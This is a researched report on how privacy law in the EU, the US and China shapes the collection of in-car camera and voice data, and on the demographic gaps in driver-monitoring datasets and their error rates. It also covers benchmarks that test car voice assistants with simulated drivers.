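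Privacy campaigners say the clause would unduly benefit large technology companies. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in *AI*, a noyb statement of 23 October 2026. The group argues that the law would assume companies' interest prevails, so they could use decades of stored personal data for almost anything involving AI. It also argues that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties.

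KIberblick disagrees on the central point, because the clause refers to the GDPR's provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. That seems the better reading of the text, but noyb's concern is reasonable, since an authority might well judge AI training less strictly if the law named it. The Board and the Supervisor considered the clause unnecessary and asked lawmakers, if they kept it, for clearer rules on the balancing test, the right to object and transparency.

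The critics include a lawyer as well as campaigners. White cites Lokke Moerel of the firm Morrison Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both could be right, because the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

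### American rules follow the company's promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so no single statute determines whether a carmaker may copy the clip. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so much depends on what the company has told its customers. A company that promises to keep cabin video in the car, as several carmakers did to Consumer Reports, and then quietly starts collecting clips risks a charge of deception. In 2024 FTC staff warned businesses against changing their privacy terms to use customers' data for AI without proper notice.

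The FTC can also seek to have a model deleted. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and the pictures from deactivated accounts. An American carmaker that trains on clips it had no right to use could face a similar order.

The main federal case against a carmaker has been about driving records. The Drive's *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe* reports that General Motors and Honda shared "driving score" data with brokers, some of whom sold it to insurers that raised customers' premiums. The FTC's order against General Motors, which became final in January 2026, bars the company for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile files on consumers. It also requires the company to get drivers'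 consent before collecting such data, with some exceptions.

California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025, mainly for making it too hard for people to exercise their privacy rights. Honda had demanded more personal information than it needed from customers who wanted to stop the company selling or sharing their data.

Both cases affect cabin recordings indirectly, although neither was about them. A regulator that insists on clear consent for a record of hard braking is unlikely to accept less for a video of the driver's face. The cases also give customers a reason to refuse consent. Someone whose insurance became more expensive because of a driving score has little reason to believe that only engineers will see a clip of them looking away from the road.

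State biometric laws, such as those of Illinois and Texas, can apply on top of the federal rules.

Reason reports that in June 2026 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, asked for public comment on a one-off experiment to develop a prototype that combines gaze, heart-rate variability, lane position and the time left before a collision. A purpose-built study like this avoids the question of customers' consent, but it won't reveal how existing systems fail in customers' cars.

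### China ties collection to driving safety

China's 2021 rules on automotive data reserve the collection of biometric features for driving safety, so the purpose of the clip is especially important. The carmaker has a strong argument because it wants the clip to repair a safety warning. Its argument would be much weaker if it wanted to use the same face to train an assistant to recognise when the driver wants music.

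In China, a safety purpose makes collection easier to justify. The position in Europe is close to the reverse. Lawmakers there put the mandatory safety warnings under a closed-loop rule that doesn't apply to convenience functions, and the AI Act's permission to check for bias seems to exclude the warnings too.

### The same clip under each set of rules

The table covers the case where the clip shows a missed distraction event, nobody uses it to identify the driver, and the driver is a private customer.

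| Rules | Copying the clip from the car | Training and testing on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current law | A separate recorder may probably save it; the company needs consent to read it | Consent, or possibly legitimate interest; explicit consent to label skin type or health; phone-use clips probably off limits |
| EU, if the Council's position becomes law | Consent still needed | Legitimate interest expressly available, with a right to object; special-category data only if incidental, unless another exception applies |
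| United States, federal | No general privacy statute; the company must not deceive customers | No general privacy statute; the FTC can seek deletion of data and models |
| Illinois, biometric law | Written notice and release if the software scans face geometry, which is disputed for gaze tracking | Same release; deletion when the purpose ends or within three years of last contact, whichever comes first |
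| Texas, biometric law | Exempt if the company uses the clip to develop AI that doesn't identify people | Same exemption |
| China | Separate consent in general | Biometric features only if the company needs them to make driving safer |

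## Who is in the existing datasets and what errors follow

Carmakers can seldom collect clips from customers' cars without asking, so most published research on driver monitoring relies on volunteers. The resulting datasets usually cover between a handful and about 100 people, most of them young. Men tend to outnumber women, and few dataset makers report ethnicity. Cost and the habit of recruiting whoever is nearby seem to limit the range of drivers more than privacy law does, although the law has made such recordings harder to share.

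### Six datasets compared

The Driver Monitoring Dataset (DMD) comes from Vicomtech, a research institute in San Sebastián, Spain. Ortega, Cañas and colleagues (2022) explain how they filmed the faces, bodies and hands of 37 people in a car and a simulator in *Challenges of Large-Scale Multi-Camera Datasets for Driver Monitoring Systems*. Fraunhofer IOSB in Karlsruhe, Germany, helped produce Drive&Act, which shows what people do while an automated car drives them.

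Two newer datasets add signals from the body. *A multimodal driver monitoring benchmark dataset for driver modeling* (Dargahi Nobari and Bertram, 2024) introduced manD 1.0, which combines face video with eye tracking, pulse and brain activity. For *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used cameras and radar to measure pulse and breathing on real roads in Guangzhou, China.

For *InCarEmo*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed people acting out emotions, tiredness and distraction in parked cars. Four of the authors work for the Chinese carmaker SERES. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, in the last row of the table, used eye movements in a driving simulation to judge how hard people were thinking.

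The figures for Drive&Act come from a comparison by Ortega and colleagues, which gives the number of drivers and their sex but not their age or ethnicity.

| Dataset | Drivers | Age | Ethnicity | Place and setting | Consent and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD | 37 (10 women, 27 men) | 21–50 | No breakdown | Spain; car and simulator | Signed GDPR consent; academic use only |
| Drive&Act | 15 (4 women, 11 men) | Not given | Not given | Germany; car cabin | Not given |
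| manD 1.0 | 50, balanced by sex; 39 in the main test group | 21–65 | Not reported | Germany; simulator | Signed consent; open download; a few people withheld their video |
| PhysDrive | 48 (24 women, 24 men) | 18–41 | Not reported | China; real roads | Signed consent; academic use only; raw video of one person openly posted |
| InCarEmo | 25, sex not reported | Not reported | Not reported | China; parked cars | Written consent; non-commercial research only |
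| Gaze study | 685 kept of 868 (54 per cent men) | 18–80 | African, Asian, European, Hispanic and Indian | Ethics approval in Armenia; simulator | Signed consent; paid |

Current research still uses small datasets like these. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) used only Drive&Act for fine-tuning, so the driver behaviour examples came from 15 people, although the models had already been trained on far larger general datasets.

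The numbers shrink further when developers set some people aside for testing. Yang and colleagues rightly kept the people in their test set out of the training set, but the test set was 10 per cent of 25 participants, which is only two or three people. Their software recognised fatigue with 85 per cent accuracy. Even if it had worked perfectly on three people, it could still fail for as many as 63 per cent of drivers, by the method used earlier for Euro NCAP's suggested sample sizes.

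Women are underrepresented in the older datasets. Ortega and colleagues compare 11 of them, including their own. The figures for one, DD-Pose, don't add up, but the other ten contain 260 drivers, of whom 84 (32 per cent) are women. Men are the majority in seven of the ten and women in one.

Older people are even scarcer. PhysDrive's drivers have an average age of 24.9, and none is over 41. *A Multidimensional Benchmark of Public EEG Datasets for Driver State Monitoring*, a review of datasets that record drivers' brain activity, found average ages of around 25 in the five that reported them. A dataset with a wide age range can still include few older people. Dargahi Nobari and Bertram recruited people from 21 to 65, but they balanced the sample only between those under and over 30, so it could contain very few people near 65. They publish each participant's age, so other researchers can check.

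Reporting on ethnicity is worse. Ortega and colleagues wanted ethnically diverse participants but give no ethnic breakdown of those they recruited. Yang and colleagues criticise existing datasets for featuring mainly Western people but don't describe their own participants' ethnicity, age or sex. The descriptions of participants in DMD, manD, PhysDrive and InCarEmo also leave out skin type and the gap between the eyelids, both of which Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to cover. To check whether a system works equally well for everyone in these datasets, researchers would have to judge those traits from the video, if they can get access to it.

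### What compliance took at the DMD

Ortega and colleagues describe how they complied with the GDPR but don't say what it cost them. Staff explained the privacy terms to each participant at the start, and every participant signed a consent form that allowed public release for research. Researchers request the recordings through a form on the website and receive access by email. By March 2022, 418 people had asked for the dataset. Anyone who finds themselves in the footage can write to Vicomtech to ask how it uses their data or to have that data removed.

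This was probably a small part of the work. The three cameras produced about 18 gigabytes a minute even after compression, and the raw recordings came to 26 terabytes. In a sample the team timed, labelling one video by hand took from one hour to more than eight, although the videos typically lasted less than ten minutes. At four hours each, the 203 videos of distraction would take about 800 hours to label. The team cut labelling time by about two-thirds with software that suggested labels for a person to correct.

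Consent also creates a continuing obligation, which is harder to plan for. Vicomtech states on the *DMD* dataset's website that it has removed material from specific participants because of a "licence revision". It doesn't explain the revision or say how many people were affected, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone withdrew consent.

Researchers who downloaded the dataset before the change may be testing their software on different people than researchers who downloaded it afterwards, which makes their results hard to compare. When someone has their data erased under the GDPR, the controller must generally tell everyone who received the data, but Vicomtech has little ability to check that hundreds of researchers have deleted their copies.

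Vicomtech withdrew much more material because it found a dataset of this size too hard to serve and maintain, a reason that had little to do with privacy. It stopped publishing the simulator recordings and all the infrared and depth video, leaving only colour video filmed in the car.

This is a serious loss, because production cameras usually work in infrared. The team had also used the simulator to film people phoning and texting as they drove, which would have been dangerous on a road. The remaining footage shows them doing so in a stationary car. Its licence allows only academic use, so carmakers can't use even this footage to develop products.

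### Who volunteers

Ortega and colleagues lacked the money to hire more people, so they used volunteers from their own institution. Other teams also recruited locally. Wang and colleagues found drivers through posters and word of mouth, and paid each 80 yuan. *ViE-Take*, a dataset about emotion and automated driving, uses 21 participants aged 23 to 29 who were recruited on a college campus. The narrow age range was meant to limit differences in emotional response and driving ability.

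That choice makes sense for an experiment on emotion, where differences between people obscure the effect under study, but a safety test needs those differences. Developers who reuse such a dataset because it is available get a sample chosen for a different purpose.

Women are underrepresented in one Chinese dataset. *A multimodal psychological, physiological and behavioural dataset for human emotions* describes 40 drivers from Chongqing, of whom nine, or 22.5 per cent, were women. *Factors influencing emotional driving*, which reuses the data, reports that China had 481 million licensed car drivers at the end of 2022, of whom 162 million, or 34 per cent, were women.

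Biased recruitment is one possible explanation for a shortage of women, but a small sample can also be badly unbalanced by chance. If researchers drew 40 people at random from China's drivers, they would get nine or fewer women about 9 per cent of the time. To avoid this, some teams fix the numbers in advance. Wang and colleagues did so for sex, and their sample had equal numbers of women and men.

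### Who refuses, and whom researchers leave out

People who dislike being filmed are probably missing from all of these datasets. In *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 people about sensors in cars. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid influencing who came forward or what they said. Several interviewees still described ways of avoiding the sensors: four wore face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras, one had bought a cover for the camera in their own car, and one avoided buying or riding in cars with cabin sensors.

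Such people might still join a study that paid them and explained its purpose, since Li and colleagues asked about everyday driving, not research. One interviewee was more tolerant of sensors when life or property was at stake, which suggests that people would be more likely to agree to help improve a safety warning than to help improve "products". The interviewees were 22 to 34 years old, and only five of the 18 were women, so the study has some of the same gaps as the driver datasets.

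The interviewees worried more about cameras and microphones than about sensors that measure the body. European law nearly reverses this ranking, because a pulse recording may be health data, while a video of the face is usually ordinary personal data. Drivers may therefore readily agree to the legally more sensitive recordings but hesitate over the video. Dargahi Nobari and Bertram sensibly let people keep their video out of the published dataset while contributing everything else.

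Refusals distort a safety test only if the software works better or worse for those who refuse than for those who take part. Suppose a share *r* of drivers refuse, and the system fails for a share *f*ᵣ of them and *f*ₚ of participants. The test then understates the true failure rate by *r*(*f*ᵣ − *f*ₚ). If 40 per cent refuse, and the system fails for 20 per cent of them and 5 per cent of participants, the true rate is 11 per cent but the test measures 5 per cent. There is reason to expect a difference, because people who cover their faces when a camera is on are harder for the software to read, and people with scars or an eye condition may be more reluctant to be filmed.

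The same formula applies to people whom researchers exclude. The gaze study has by far the largest and most varied sample in the table, but it excluded 183 of its 868 participants, or 21 per cent. It kept only people whose eye recordings and memory-task scores were good enough. That was reasonable for a study of mental load, but the people whose eyes the tracker can't follow matter most in a test of a distraction warning. If a system failed for 5 per cent of those kept and half of those excluded, its overall failure rate would be about 15 per cent.

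Simulators also exclude people who get motion sickness. Eleven of the 50 participants in manD got it, and Dargahi Nobari and Bertram published those participants' data separately. If older drivers are more prone to motion sickness, a simulator study will lose them even when it has recruited enough.

### Employees and fleet drivers

Fleets of lorries, vans and taxis could supply much larger datasets. A company that films all its drivers avoids the problem of refusals because the drivers can't easily say no, which also makes their consent doubtful under the GDPR. High participation is therefore a reason to look more closely at how the company got drivers to agree.

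Even a complete record of a haulage firm's drivers would be a poor sample of the public, because lorry drivers are overwhelmingly men of working age and licensing rules exclude people with some medical conditions. Fleet recordings are most useful for studying real fatigue on long drives and at night, which volunteers in a parked car can only imitate.

Drivers' views of cameras at work depend on what the cameras are for. A ride-hailing driver told Li and colleagues that an audio recording had saved them from a penalty after a passenger complained. Another, who had rented a car from a ride-hailing company, accepted video as a way to settle disputes but would have been uncomfortable if the car had also collected biometric data. A third, who drove a company car, sang and made personal calls in it during lunch breaks and didn't want the employer to know.

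Researchers can include working drivers without relying on their employers. *Remote Photoplethysmography and Motion Tracking Convolutional Neural Network* describes MDAD, a dataset of 28 men and 24 women aged 22 to 53, recorded on real roads in vehicles that included taxis and trucks.

For consent to be credible, the researchers should approach drivers directly, pay them, and keep the employer from learning who refused. That would bring back some volunteer bias, but a developer can at least measure it by comparing participants with the whole workforce.

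The same question arises in a milder form for Vicomtech's volunteers, because they belonged to the institution that filmed them. Nothing suggests that anyone pressured them, but a company that tests its software on its own staff should expect a regulator to ask whether those employees could comfortably refuse.

### What has been measured about errors

Few published studies measure how driver monitoring errors differ between demographic groups. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) argues that researchers had ignored bias in software that estimates gaze directly from images, although they had often found it in other kinds of facial analysis. It attributes this to published gaze datasets, which record where people are looking but not their demographic group. The paper compares groups on gaze estimation in general, so its results can't replace a test of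 the infrared cameras in cars.

The most direct evidence on skin colour comes from an older paper, *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019). The researchers trained drowsiness detectors on public datasets and tested them on a more representative set of people. Detectors trained on two of the datasets, NTHU and DROZY, correctly judged whether a driver was alert or drowsy only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that such models do not work well for dark-skinned people.

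That result shows that a detector can perform much worse on new people in new conditions, but not how much of the drop is due to skin colour. The new recordings probably also differed from the training data in lighting, camera and the way people showed tiredness, and any of these could have caused errors. If the test set included no light-skinned people, there was no comparison group. If it did include them, the overall score of 50 per cent suggests that the detectors failed for them too.

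The same paper has a more convincing result for a third dataset, CEW. Detectors trained on it seemed to do well overall but failed systematically for certain groups within the test set. Because those groups were in the same test set as everyone else, a general mismatch between datasets is a less likely explanation.

Sex balance didn't prevent the failures. NTHU has 18 women and 18 men, and detectors trained on it still did no better than chance.

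The researchers found the groups for which detection failed by using a visualisation method that needs no labels for race or ethnicity. This could help developers avoid collecting special-category data, although a lawyer might object that sorting faces by appearance can reveal ethnic origin anyway. A follow-up, *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), tried to correct the failures with image-generating AI. According to that paper, the problem matters in Africa because the continent had 2 per cent of the world's cars but about 20 per cent of road deaths.

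Skin colour may cause fewer errors in the cameras now in production, which use near-infrared light. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs much less near-infrared light than visible light, so faces of different colours look more alike to an infrared camera. Somebody still has to measure the remaining differences, and the DMD's infrared video is no longer public. Infrared light doesn't solve the problems caused by narrow eyes, thick glasses frames or drooping eyelids. Published error rates for driver monitoring systems are even harder to find for these traits, and for age and sex, than for skin colour.

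Pulse measurement is a separate case because a colour camera reads the pulse from the skin. Wang and colleagues list several datasets whose makers deliberately varied skin colour, but all are synthetic or recorded indoors. The three driving datasets in their comparison, including PhysDrive, varied conditions such as lighting and movement instead. These datasets therefore offer little help to a carmaker that wants to know whether a camera can read a dark-skinned driver's pulse on a real road.

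A newer experiment shows that errors can cluster in particular people even within one small dataset. In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) used manD to train software to detect situations that demand a lot from the driver, based on face video, pulse and skin conductance. It missed 17 per cent of these situations.

The team then changed the software to give no answer when its uncertainty was high and switch to a safety response instead. After this change, it wrongly reported low demand in only 5 per cent of high-demand cases, but it gave no answer in another 13 per cent.

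Qiu and colleagues chose the cut-off for an acceptable level of risk using some participants, and it shifted when they applied it to others. The hardest cases were participant 10 in the anger scenario, participant 16 in the sadness scenario and participant 9 in the fear scenario. The researchers didn't compare demographic groups, so the result can't show whether age or skin colour had an effect. It does suggest that a manufacturer can't assume a cut-off tuned on one set of drivers will give the same miss rate on another.

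They also found that a model given only the name of the scenario did almost as well as the software that monitored the driver. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high-demand and low-demand cases, was 90.9 per cent, against 91.0 per cent for the software. Software can therefore score well on a staged dataset by recognising the scenario. This problem affects everyone in the dataset, and recruiting more varied participants wouldn't fix it.

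### How much of this is due to privacy law

The datasets described here from outside Europe are no larger or more varied than the European ones, which suggests that the GDPR is not the main reason datasets are small and narrow. The three European video datasets, DMD, Drive&Act and manD, have an average of 34 drivers. The four from China, PhysDrive, InCarEmo, ViE-Take and the Chongqing dataset, also average about 34.

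The United States has no general federal privacy law, but *UL-DD* (2025), a drowsiness dataset from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, covers at most 35 people, since its 1,400 minutes of recordings make up 35 sessions of 40 minutes each.

This comparison is rough and covers only a few datasets. China's rules are not lax either, since they treat images and sound from cars as sensitive. University ethics committees everywhere also tend to require informed consent, which narrows the difference between countries. But the comparison does not support the idea that European researchers would have recorded many more people under another law.

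Datasets also did not shrink after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the comparison by Ortega and colleagues, the six datasets from 2013 to 2017 average 17 drivers and the five from 2019 to 2021 average 36. Not all of them are European, and interest in machine learning was growing, so datasets could have grown even faster without the law.

The researchers mostly give reasons other than data-protection law for their choice of participants and settings. Ortega and colleagues say they relied on volunteers from their institution because resources were limited. ViE-Take sought young participants of similar ages. Several teams used simulators, parked cars or acted drowsiness because recording the real behaviour in traffic could kill someone.

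Paying 177 drivers at PhysDrive's rate of 80 yuan each would have cost only 14,160 yuan, or about $2,000. Staff time is the larger expense, because each participant in manD took about two hours and staff then have to label the recordings.

Privacy law more plausibly explains the missing information on ethnicity, which is special-category data in the EU. Yet PhysDrive and InCarEmo, which were made in China, don't report it either. The gaze study asked people which ethnic group they belonged to. European researchers can do the same if volunteers give explicit consent.

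The law most clearly affects what researchers share after recording. Wang and colleagues openly posted processed radar data for all 48 drivers but raw video for only one, who had agreed to publication without a data release agreement. They cite the recordings' privacy sensitivity and storage limits. Such restrictions make it harder to combine small datasets into a larger one. Even here, the strictness of the law doesn't predict how open a dataset will be. Researchers can download manD, which was made under the GDPR, from a public archive, but they have to request UL-DD from its authors.

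It is hard to tell whether a company withholds recordings for privacy or for commercial secrecy, because a company that doesn't want to help its competitors can truthfully say that its recordings show people's faces. Wang and colleagues note that most earlier work on radar monitoring in cars relied on private data, which left researchers without a common test. But privacy law would rarely stop a supplier from publishing its sample sizes and error rates for each group. When those figures are missing, commercial secrecy or a lack of pressure from regulators is a more likely explanation than privacy law.

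## Testing voice assistants with and without real drivers' speech

Private details are harder to remove from speech than from gaze data. A car can delete the image of a driver once it has calculated the angle of their gaze. A voice assistant turns sound into words, which are often more private than the sound. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, in *What Are You Doing?*, give the example of a driver who asks for directions to a Mr Bergheim, who has emailed the address, and for a fast-charging stop if the battery drops below 10 per cent. A transcript of that request reveals whom the driver is visiting and names a man who isn't in the car and has not consented to data collection.

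A developer can crop a camera image to the driver's seat, but a microphone also picks up passengers' voices, including children's. An assistant that runs on a remote server can't answer unless the car sends it data.

### Where one request leaves copies

The driver activates the voice assistant by pressing a button or saying a wake word such as "Hey, Kia!" A small program, usually running in the car, listens continuously for the wake word and stores only the last few seconds of sound, overwriting the rest. If it mistakes part of a conversation for the wake word, the car may send out speech that nobody meant for the assistant.

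Speech recognition comes next, and it can create the first lasting copy. According to Kia's *Connected Services Privacy Notice* (2025), the car sends voice samples to Cerence, its speech supplier, which turns them into text, interprets them if necessary and returns the result. Cerence knows each user by an ID that isn't linked to the vehicle identification number, so Kia concludes that Cerence can't identify anyone. That conclusion seems too confident, because a request to visit a named person, such as Mr Bergheim, could identify both him and his visitor.

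A language model then selects an action, which often requires more information than the request contains. Mercedes-Benz (2026) describes an assistant that has a short-term memory and draws on the internet and Google Maps. To find Mr Bergheim's address, an assistant would also have to search the driver's contacts and emails. Each outside service involved could keep a copy of the data it receives.

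A company may also log a driver's whole exchange with a voice assistant as interaction data. In its connected-vehicle notice, Mercedes-Benz (2025) lists voice commands among the data on how people use the car. It also states in its American privacy notice that vehicle data may include recordings made to support voice services.

Mercedes-Benz lets drivers keep their voices from leaving the car by switching to onboard speech recognition, which is enough for changing the temperature. A restaurant search would still have to leave the car, but only as text.

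### What two carmakers keep

Mercedes-Benz describes its voice service in a German privacy notice for its online services, *Datenschutzhinweise für die Digitalen Extras und smart control Dienste* (2025). The table compares this notice with Kia's European notice of April 2025.

| | Mercedes-Benz | Kia |
|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps speech | Three months after the last request | As long as necessary; no fixed period |
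| How long it keeps the AI assistant's context, such as conversation topics | Up to one hour per request | No fixed period |
| Legal ground for improving speech recognition | Consent | Legitimate interest |
| Who tells other users of the car | The customer, who must also get any consent needed | The customer |

Read literally, Mercedes's three-month period restarts with every request, so someone who used the assistant once a week could have years of recordings on file. In practice, Mercedes may delete each recording after three months. Kia's rule is vaguer still, because one of its purposes, improving the service, has no obvious end.

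Kia asks for consent before using data about the car's performance and operation to improve its products, but not before using voice recordings to improve speech recognition, although most people would probably consider their voice more private than their car's performance.

The EDPB limits the ePrivacy exception for requested services to data those services strictly need, and the car can answer a question without using the recording to improve later software. Kia's approach is therefore hard to reconcile with the exception, even though Kia states that customers expressly request a service when they activate it.

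Mercedes asks for consent, but it also claims a legitimate interest in anonymising all the personal data from its online services, so that it can use the results for development and pass them to others. Customers can object to the sharing. Names and addresses in the middle of a sentence make speech difficult to anonymise. For example, deleting the driver's name from the earlier request would still leave Mr Bergheim's.

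Neither company mentions training AI in its description of the voice service. Improving speech recognition usually involves training, so customers would understand the choice better if the companies said so.

### Passengers, children and wiretap laws

Mercedes makes its customers responsible for informing authorised co-users and anyone else who drives the car. A passenger who never drives is in neither group, even though the microphone can pick up their speech. Kia asks customers to inform other "users/drivers", which also leaves it unclear whether passengers are included. Few drivers will explain a privacy notice to their passengers.

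Eavesdropping laws protect conversations in ways they don't protect silent video. Germany makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without authority. In the United States, federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

A driver who asks the car for directions is deliberately talking to the assistant, so the company can reasonably argue that the driver agreed to let it process the request. That argument is much weaker if the assistant wakes by mistake while the driver is talking to a passenger. Neither of them meant to address the car, so the company may lack consent even under the more lenient federal rule. But engineers need examples of these mistakes to stop the assistant from waking when it shouldn't. They could record volunteers chatting in a car, or let the driver and passenger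 decide afterwards whether to send the clip.

When an online service in the EU relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for a child under 16, although member states can lower the age to 13. American law requires verifiable parental consent before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows it is dealing with a child. A car's assistant is for general use, so the American requirement depends on whether the company knows that a speaker is a child. A company that estimates speakers' ages to choose suitable music may acquire that knowledge.

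In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept Alexa recordings of children for too long. The Federal Trade Commission pointed out that such recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Carmakers have a legitimate need for some children's speech, for example to check that the assistant won't open a window when a child in the back seat tells it to. A study that recruits families can get the parents' consent before recording, but a carmaker that collects customers' recordings often won't know that a child is speaking until it has stored the voice.

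### Tests with simulated drivers

Most recent published tests of in-car assistants avoid these problems by not recording drivers. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test developed at BMW, replaces the driver with a language model. The model is given a goal and a persona with an age from 18 to 65, a conversational style and a level of technical knowledge. It exchanges text messages with the assistant, which has 58 tools for tasks such as finding routes and changing the car's settings. The assistant must follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. The test's 100 contacts and 100 calendar entries are invented.

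CAR-bench has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that are impossible because the researchers removed a tool or some information, and 50 with an ambiguous request. On the impossible tasks, the assistant has to admit that it can't help. The researchers ran each task three times, since a driver needs an assistant that works every time. GPT-5, the best model overall, handled 18 of the 50 ambiguous requests in all three runs, 16 in one or two, and 16 in none. Newer models may well do better. The benchmark has grown to 254 public tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026).

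Running a simulated driver through all 100 ordinary tasks cost about eight US cents, but simulated drivers make mistakes. In a separate check, the researchers ran GPT-5 five times on each of the 240 tasks and read every failed conversation. On 18 tasks, the simulated driver's errors were the only reason GPT-5 didn't succeed all five times.

The assistants did about equally well with every persona. This result doesn't fully support Kirmayr and colleagues' interpretation that current models adapt to different kinds of users, because a simulated 65-year-old is the same language model with a different instruction, and it never speaks aloud. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which studied the customer-service benchmark that CAR-bench builds on, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

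For *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, a second team that included BMW researchers (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) ran 8,550 text conversations between simulated drivers and a carmaker's prototype assistant, using six different language models to power the assistant. In 2,895 of them, the simulated driver tried to make the assistant fail, for instance by changing the subject and then returning to it, or by asking for something dangerous. The assistant failed in 82.7 per cent of these conversations, compared with 19.2 per cent when the simulated driver wasn't trying to cause failures.

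The researchers used another language model to judge which conversations had failed. To check its judgments, they asked 12 people to rate 37 conversations. Agreement between the model and the raters was about as high as agreement among the raters.

Other tests use prepared questions or commands:

- *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) tested a BMW system that answers questions about the car's manual. The organisers chose an AI judge with the help of 1,000 questions and answers that a language model had written and people had checked.
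- *From Intent to Action* (2026) uses 202 scenarios to test whether language models authorise the right voice commands.
- *DRIVE* (2025) generates in-car conversations with the hesitations and false starts of natural speech. Two people compared them with an older dataset.
- *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) used live speech. Someone spoke 30 set commands into a laptop with a noise-cancelling microphone, and the researchers compared the responses of four language models with those of a simple keyword program. Agreement with that program doesn't prove that a response was right.

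### Testing what an assistant remembers

Simulation is most useful where recording real people would be most intrusive. Without it, researchers would have to record a family for weeks or months to test whether an assistant remembers their preferences. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) instead uses 150 fictional people in groups of three who share a car. It contains 500 requests that depend on preferences from earlier events, with an average history of more than 80 events.

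*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) warns that in a shared car, a stored preference or instruction may later affect someone other than the person who gave it. If one parent tells the assistant about a medical appointment, it shouldn't mention the clinic to the next driver. Researchers can test for this privacy failure with an invented patient.

In *CarMem*, BMW researchers Kirmayr, Stappen and colleagues designed an assistant whose memory stores preferences only in predefined categories. They explain that unregulated collection of preferences raises serious concerns about privacy and trust, especially in places with strict rules, such as Europe.

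The EDPB wants owners to have a simple way to delete all personal data from the dashboard when a car changes ownership. But Kia warns that restoring the factory settings doesn't deactivate its online services, so a seller has to do that separately.

### Why researchers avoid real logs

Privacy is seldom the stated reason for simulating drivers. Kirmayr and colleagues simulated them for CAR-bench to run long conversations at scale. Negi and colleagues used text so that speech-recognition errors wouldn't be confused with mistakes in the conversation. *DRIVE* mentions under the heading of privacy that it involves no real user data, but that may be a benefit of the method rather than the reason for it.

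A carmaker with permission to use every log would still need simulation to test a new assistant. In a log, the driver's second sentence is a reply to what the old assistant said. If the new assistant answers differently, the recorded reply may no longer make sense, so a person or a program has to play the driver.

Privacy law would not explain why these tests use text, since the researchers could have paid volunteers to read the same requests aloud. Carmakers may still have privacy reasons that their researchers don't publish, and a company can share an invented calendar much more easily than a customer's.

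### What recorded volunteers add

*AISHELL-5* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can record and publish a large amount of speech in cars. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of Mandarin in a hybrid electric car, with a microphone by each door and a headset for every speaker. Two to four people talked about whatever they liked for about ten minutes at a time. The researchers varied the car's speed, up to 120 km/h, and its window, air conditioning and stereo settings to create more than 60 driving conditions. One author works for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

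The recordings were hard for software to transcribe. The usual measure in Mandarin is the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number actually spoken. The best model had an error rate of 16.7 per cent when the researchers supplied the times at which each person spoke, and 47.2 per cent when it had to detect those times itself. This test is demanding because several people chatting are usually harder to understand than a driver giving a short command.

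Recordings from cars were especially useful for training. A model trained only on about 190 hours of audio from AISHELL-5 had an error rate of 26.1 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, a general model trained on 520,000 hours. The AISHELL-5 model was trained and tested on recordings from the same car, so it might do less well in another. Even so, the result suggests that a modest volunteer study can be more useful than a much larger collection of unrelated speech.

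The dataset can't show whether the software understands everyone equally well. Dai and colleagues describe their participants as having "no notable accents", which rules out a test of regional speech. They don't report error rates by sex or age. Their transcripts record each speaker's gender, so other researchers could compare men and women, but each test set has only six speakers. The total number of speakers is also uncertain, because the text gives 260 participants but the table adds up to 165.

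### What generated requests leave out

A text-only test can completely hide unequal treatment. Suppose speech recognition correctly transcribes 95 per cent of requests from people with a standard accent and 75 per cent from people with a strong regional one. If the assistant handles 80 per cent of the correct transcripts and none of the others, it works for 76 per cent of requests from the first group and 60 per cent from the second. A text-only test would give 80 per cent for both. Researchers would need about 130 speakers from each group, each making one request, to detect the real difference reliably.

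A language model can write in dialect, but the text doesn't show how people pronounce the words. Car noise is easier to supply. AISHELL-5 includes 40 hours of it without speech, which developers can add to clean recordings. The result won't fully reproduce speech recorded while driving, because people speak louder and differently in noise.

Interruptions and stress are harder to imitate. A driver may stop mid-sentence to brake, then continue as if the assistant had understood. *DRIVE* can generate the interrupted sentence but not the strain in the driver's voice. Yang and colleagues had volunteers perform scripted conversations in parked cars. AISHELL-5 contains natural conversation in moving traffic, but the speakers are talking to each other, not to an assistant.

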